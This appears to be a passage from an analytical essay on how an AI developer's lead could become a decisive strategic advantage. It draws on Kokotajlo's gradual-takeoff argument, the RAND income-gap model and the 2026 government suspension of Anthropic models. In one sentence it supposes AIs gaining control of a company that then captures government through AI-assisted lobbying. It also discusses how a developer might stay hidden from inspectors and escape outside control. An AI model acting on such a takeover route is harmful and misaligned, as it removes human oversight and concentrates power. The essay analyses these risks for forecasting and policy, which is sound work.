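| 1 | 4.7-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 1.4 | 10-fold | 43-fold |

The advantage keeps growing as long as r is at least 1, but eventually stops growing if r is below 1. Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, so the advantage can't grow forever.

In practice, rivals do copy one another. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". He quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex, as saying that access to GPT-6 Astra before its release let OpenAI bring some plans forward by six months. Rivals can pay to use the leaders' public models, as Meta reportedly does with Claude for billions of dollars a year, but not the unreleased ones. Paying for this access is also expensive for a small developer. If a thousand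 researchers used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher, the agent use would cost about $150 million over 250 working days, slightly more than MiniMax's entire research compute spending for a year.

A constant delay in copying also matters more as progress speeds up. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a rival that gets every method four months late has methods about half as efficient as the leader's. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same delay makes the leader's methods about 470 times as efficient as the rival's. Rivals would have to copy ten times as fast to keep the gap from growing. AI can help them figure out how a method works, but they would still need about three months for a large training run. The leader has to train its models too, so the gap would grow most if the leader could keep improving an existing model without starting a new run.

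## When a lead becomes decisive

Even a developer whose methods are several hundred times as efficient as a rival's gains power over others only if nobody can copy those methods, take away its hardware or order it to stop. How big a lead must be to be decisive therefore depends on what the developer is supposed to be able to do with it.

### Market leads, economic dominance and world domination

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a strategic advantage decisive if it was great enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This definition covers only the ability to dominate. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) points out that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that could have conquered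 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

A market lead is far weaker than a decisive one. In June 2026, Anthropic briefly had what may have been the most capable model in the world, but the company switched it off because of one letter from the US Commerce Department.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, describes something between the two. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that reinforces itself, so that the income gap between two economies keeps growing and the follower cannot realistically close it in time. The richer side might never force anyone to do anything.

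It can be hard to recognise a decisive strategic advantage even in hindsight. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do so.

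### What a lead in months is worth

People usually state AI leads in months, but the same number of months can mean very different things. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, and a rival gets none of the leader's improvements until L years later, then

leader's advantage = g^L

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead makes each unit of the leader's compute as useful as 1.8 units of a rival's. If it grows 10-billion-fold a year, the same lead makes each unit as useful as about 300 of the rival's. Both rates are illustrative. The first matches Ho's best guess about recent progress, but nobody has observed anything like the second.

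*Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes the extreme case, in which China is six months ahead one evening and has fusion power and starships the next morning. The paper expresses doubt that this could happen while compute is the limiting resource.

The pace could also change partway. Bostrom gives an example in which AI takes a year to get from human level to far beyond it. The first nine months are slow, and the last three are fast because the AI now does most of the work of improving itself. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the fast stretch until month 15. If the lead were one month, the rival would enter the fast stretch in month 10, two months before the leader finished. In this example, the leader gets through the fast stretch alone only if its lead is longer than three months.

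### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one rival could come to dominate the others even if progress is gradual.

He reasoned that for much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably too short to let anyone conquer their rivals, but that it was plausibly long enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, because technology changed faster. If AI sped up progress by another factor of 10 to 100, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today. A company could keep one for a few years by hoarding its ideas, while its success attracted more talent and investment. Rivals would have much less time to get secrets through spies and leaks than they did during the Industrial Revolution, and they would have to get them from one company rather than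 a whole economy.

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is then one year ahead. If the rival's pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

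Whether it can get them depends on where new ideas come from. If every developer finds all its own ideas and shares none, the leader stays the same number of months ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals can use most of the same ideas, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Grace made a related point in 2014, that as long as most improvements to a project's AI come from outside the project, the rest of the world must be improving about as fast.

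Under the corrected argument, a company could still dominate. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead, though he gave no calculation for that figure. A company could reach that share by keeping automated researchers to itself. He imagined the company gaining control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, usually after AIs had gained control of the company.

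### A secret method on a large share of the world's chips

A sudden breakthrough that nobody else knows about would avoid the problem of shared progress. If the method makes both training and running AI more efficient, a developer with a share s of the world's compute can do more with it than everyone else combined once

gain > (1 − s) ÷ s

The table also gives the lead that would produce such a gain at each of the stipulated rates.

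| Share of world compute | Gain needed | Lead needed, tenfold a year | Lead needed, ten factors of ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 24 months | 73 days |
| 8.5% (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 11 | 12 months | 38 days |
| 20% | 4 | 7 months | 22 days |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2 months | 6 days |

Having the most compute helps most in making a lead decisive. A developer with 40% of the world's chips could outdo everyone else combined with a fairly ordinary improvement, provided it kept the improvement secret. A developer with 1% would need a discovery far larger than most in the historical record.

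The formula assumes that the developer can switch all its chips to the new method at once, but most of them are already serving customers or running other research. If there were a hardware overhang, rivals could also use the spare chips as soon as they learned the secret.

Having more effective compute than everyone else could bring a lot of power, though that isn't the same as world domination. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* observes that if AI can do most jobs, the amount of AI a country or company can run will matter to its economic power much as labour does today.

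### What stands in the way

At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have needed a lead of about a year to outdo the rest of the world at the slower rate. The leading American companies appear to be within months of one another.

Keeping a secret for longer is hard. The AI Futures Project thinks all the big companies are within about a year of each other because they constantly take one another's methods. A developer could try to stop this by isolating its researchers on a guarded base without phones, but many of them would quit and its work would slow down. If AI does research at many times human speed, though, leaks may be too slow for rivals to keep up, because hiring and spying depend on people. Kokotajlo expects this to help the leader but doesn't know whether it would help enough.

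Turning better software into physical power also takes time. Sytsma cites construction times of 15 months to five and a half years for data centres, and two and a half to six and a half years for chip factories. A developer with a three-month lead can't build an industrial base before its rivals catch up. But cyberattacks and political persuasion don't need new factories, so the most worrying uses of a short lead are probably of this kind.

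A company is also very small compared with the world. In Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. Developers are larger now, but Anthropic's revenue, which was equivalent to about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, would still have to grow more than 2,000-fold to match the world economy of more than $100 trillion.

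Another participant objected that a project doesn't need half the economy if it can control the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought that other people would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company take theirs. He allowed for an exception if the relative value of resources changed very suddenly. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then own 90% of what mattered. A secret method that made AI chips far more valuable could have this effect, but mainly for a company that already had many chips.

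Governments may intervene before a lead becomes decisive. Bostrom expected them to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, and to steal or even destroy one abroad. He also warned that they might not notice a project in time, or might not understand what they saw.

### The RAND model

Sytsma's model describes a slower route to dominance, in which a lead grows over years through income and investment. It has two economic blocs and follows the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI (x), in how widely it uses AI (z), in hardware (h) and in income (y). The advantages are logarithms, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the initial head start has faded, they change each year by

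change in x = a × x + β × z

change in z = b × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)

change in h = c × h + μ × y

The letters a, b and c describe how each gap changes by itself. If a is −0.2, the gap in quality closes by about 20% a year as the follower copies the leader. If a is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps produce still better AI. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much of any extra income goes into hardware. The term with τ slows the spread of AI when there isn't enough hardware to run it, and is zero otherwise. During a shortage, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

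A positive a always makes the lead grow in the end. If a is negative, the lead can still grow when hardware is plentiful, provided that

β × ρ > a × b

With a and b both at −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel because using AI improves it, and improving it leads to more use.

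When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the condition becomes

β × μ > a × (c + μ)

In this case, the leader has to turn its extra income into hardware fast enough to outpace the follower's copying. At the midpoints of the ranges Sytsma used (taking only negative values of a), the leader's side of this comparison is 0.026 and the follower's is 0.028, so the lead would just barely fade. Slightly heavier investment would make it permanent.

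Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of them, and in about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. The results depend heavily on whether a is positive or negative.

| | AI progress feeds on itself (a above 0) | It doesn't (a below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations, approximately | 2,500 | 1,500 |
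| Reached a 100-fold income gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share | 78% | 5% |
| Median time to reach it | 10 years | 14.5 years |
| Prevented by a strong response at a fivefold gap | 12% | 93% |

The split in the first row follows from Sytsma's choice of range. He drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. The overall result is therefore not a probability. Someone who thought there was only a 20% chance of a positive a would expect about 20% of the runs to reach a 100-fold gap, instead of half. Sytsma acknowledges that the values of β and ρ are also guesses.

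Of the 82 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap without self-feeding progress, 80 did so by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two got there through the flywheel alone, because the leader usually ran short of hardware as it used more AI.

The strong response in the last row combines tight controls on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's construction of infrastructure. Acting earlier worked better. But the follower has to impose these controls on the leader, and the leading country is currently the one best placed to restrict chips, so China couldn't easily use this policy against the United States. Limiting the leader's access to other countries' markets might be more realistic, but it prevented a 100-fold gap in at most 19% of the cases without self-feeding progress.

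The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out alliances and assumes the follower doesn't try harder as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if the follower did, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. He stresses in his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* that the model traces income, not military or geopolitical power. It also treats each bloc as a single actor, so we can't use it to predict whether one company inside the leading bloc would end up in charge.

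### Who can cut off a developer's compute

Chip suppliers have great power over who gets the next generation of hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, the world's best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands has built. The United States has used its influence over this supply chain to restrict sales to China since 2022.

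A supplier can't switch off chips it has already delivered, so refusing to supply more harms a developer only gradually. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a developer that receives no new chips will still have 74% of its original share after three months and 30% after a year. The cutoff could ruin the developer's long-term prospects but would do little to stop a breakthrough that unfolds within weeks.

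The owner of a data centre can take back or switch off chips that are already running. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic will let it take its chips back on 90 days' notice. That is quick by the chip industry's standards, but efficiency would improve almost 300-fold during the notice period at the faster stipulated rate. An owner willing to break the contract could cut off the power immediately.

Governments can act even faster. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models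 stayed available.

The government was apparently worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find security flaws in software. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

The order stretched existing law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or code, as a controlled technology, or counted using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it the power to regulate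 such access. One of Anthropic's customers, with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

On June 26, the department let selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

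Anthropic kept control of its chips during those 19 days, and the order didn't bar its American employees from using the models. The order is therefore better evidence that a government can stop a company from selling AI than that it could stop one from using AI privately. The government also knew about Fable 5, because Anthropic had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with government staff before the launch. It might know much less about an unannounced model.

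A government could also take over a project instead of stopping it. Any decisive advantage would then belong to the state, or to whoever controlled the state. Christiano considers this more plausible than a company dominating the world alone. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily.

### Conditions and warning signs

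Controlling the most compute would be decisive only if several conditions held at once. Some of them would leave traces that outsiders could see.

| Condition | Sign that it is being met |
|---|---|
| The method's gain is large enough for the developer's share of compute | Its models jump far above the trend in the length of task they can complete, without a matching increase in hardware |
| Rivals can't copy the method in time | They stay behind for longer than the few months that earlier methods took them |
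| The developer can move enough chips to the method | It limits customers' use or delays products while its data centres keep drawing full power |
| The AI's work gives the developer power outside its data centres | Its income and hardware purchases rise much faster than its rivals', or it can break into systems that nobody else can |
| Nobody stops the developer in time | It owns its chips or has contracts that are hard to end, and officials either can't inspect its unreleased models or support what it is doing |

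If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. They aren't independent, because a large enough gain would make most of the other conditions easier to meet. A developer with far better AI could improve its security, find profitable uses sooner and perhaps persuade officials to leave it alone. The chance of meeting all five could therefore be well above the product of their separate chances.

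Sytsma recommends watching how fast AI use spreads, how much money goes into hardware and how much developers learn from that use. These are good indicators of a lead that grows over years, but they would be too slow to detect one that becomes decisive within weeks, especially if the developer kept its best model private.

The same sign can also have an innocent cause. A developer may withhold a model because it is worried about misuse, or limit its customers because it has too many, as Moonshot did in July 2026.

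Evaluators working inside the company could measure the method's compute-equivalent gain directly, in training runs of several sizes. They would also need to see how the company divides its chips between customers and research, a split that could change within days.
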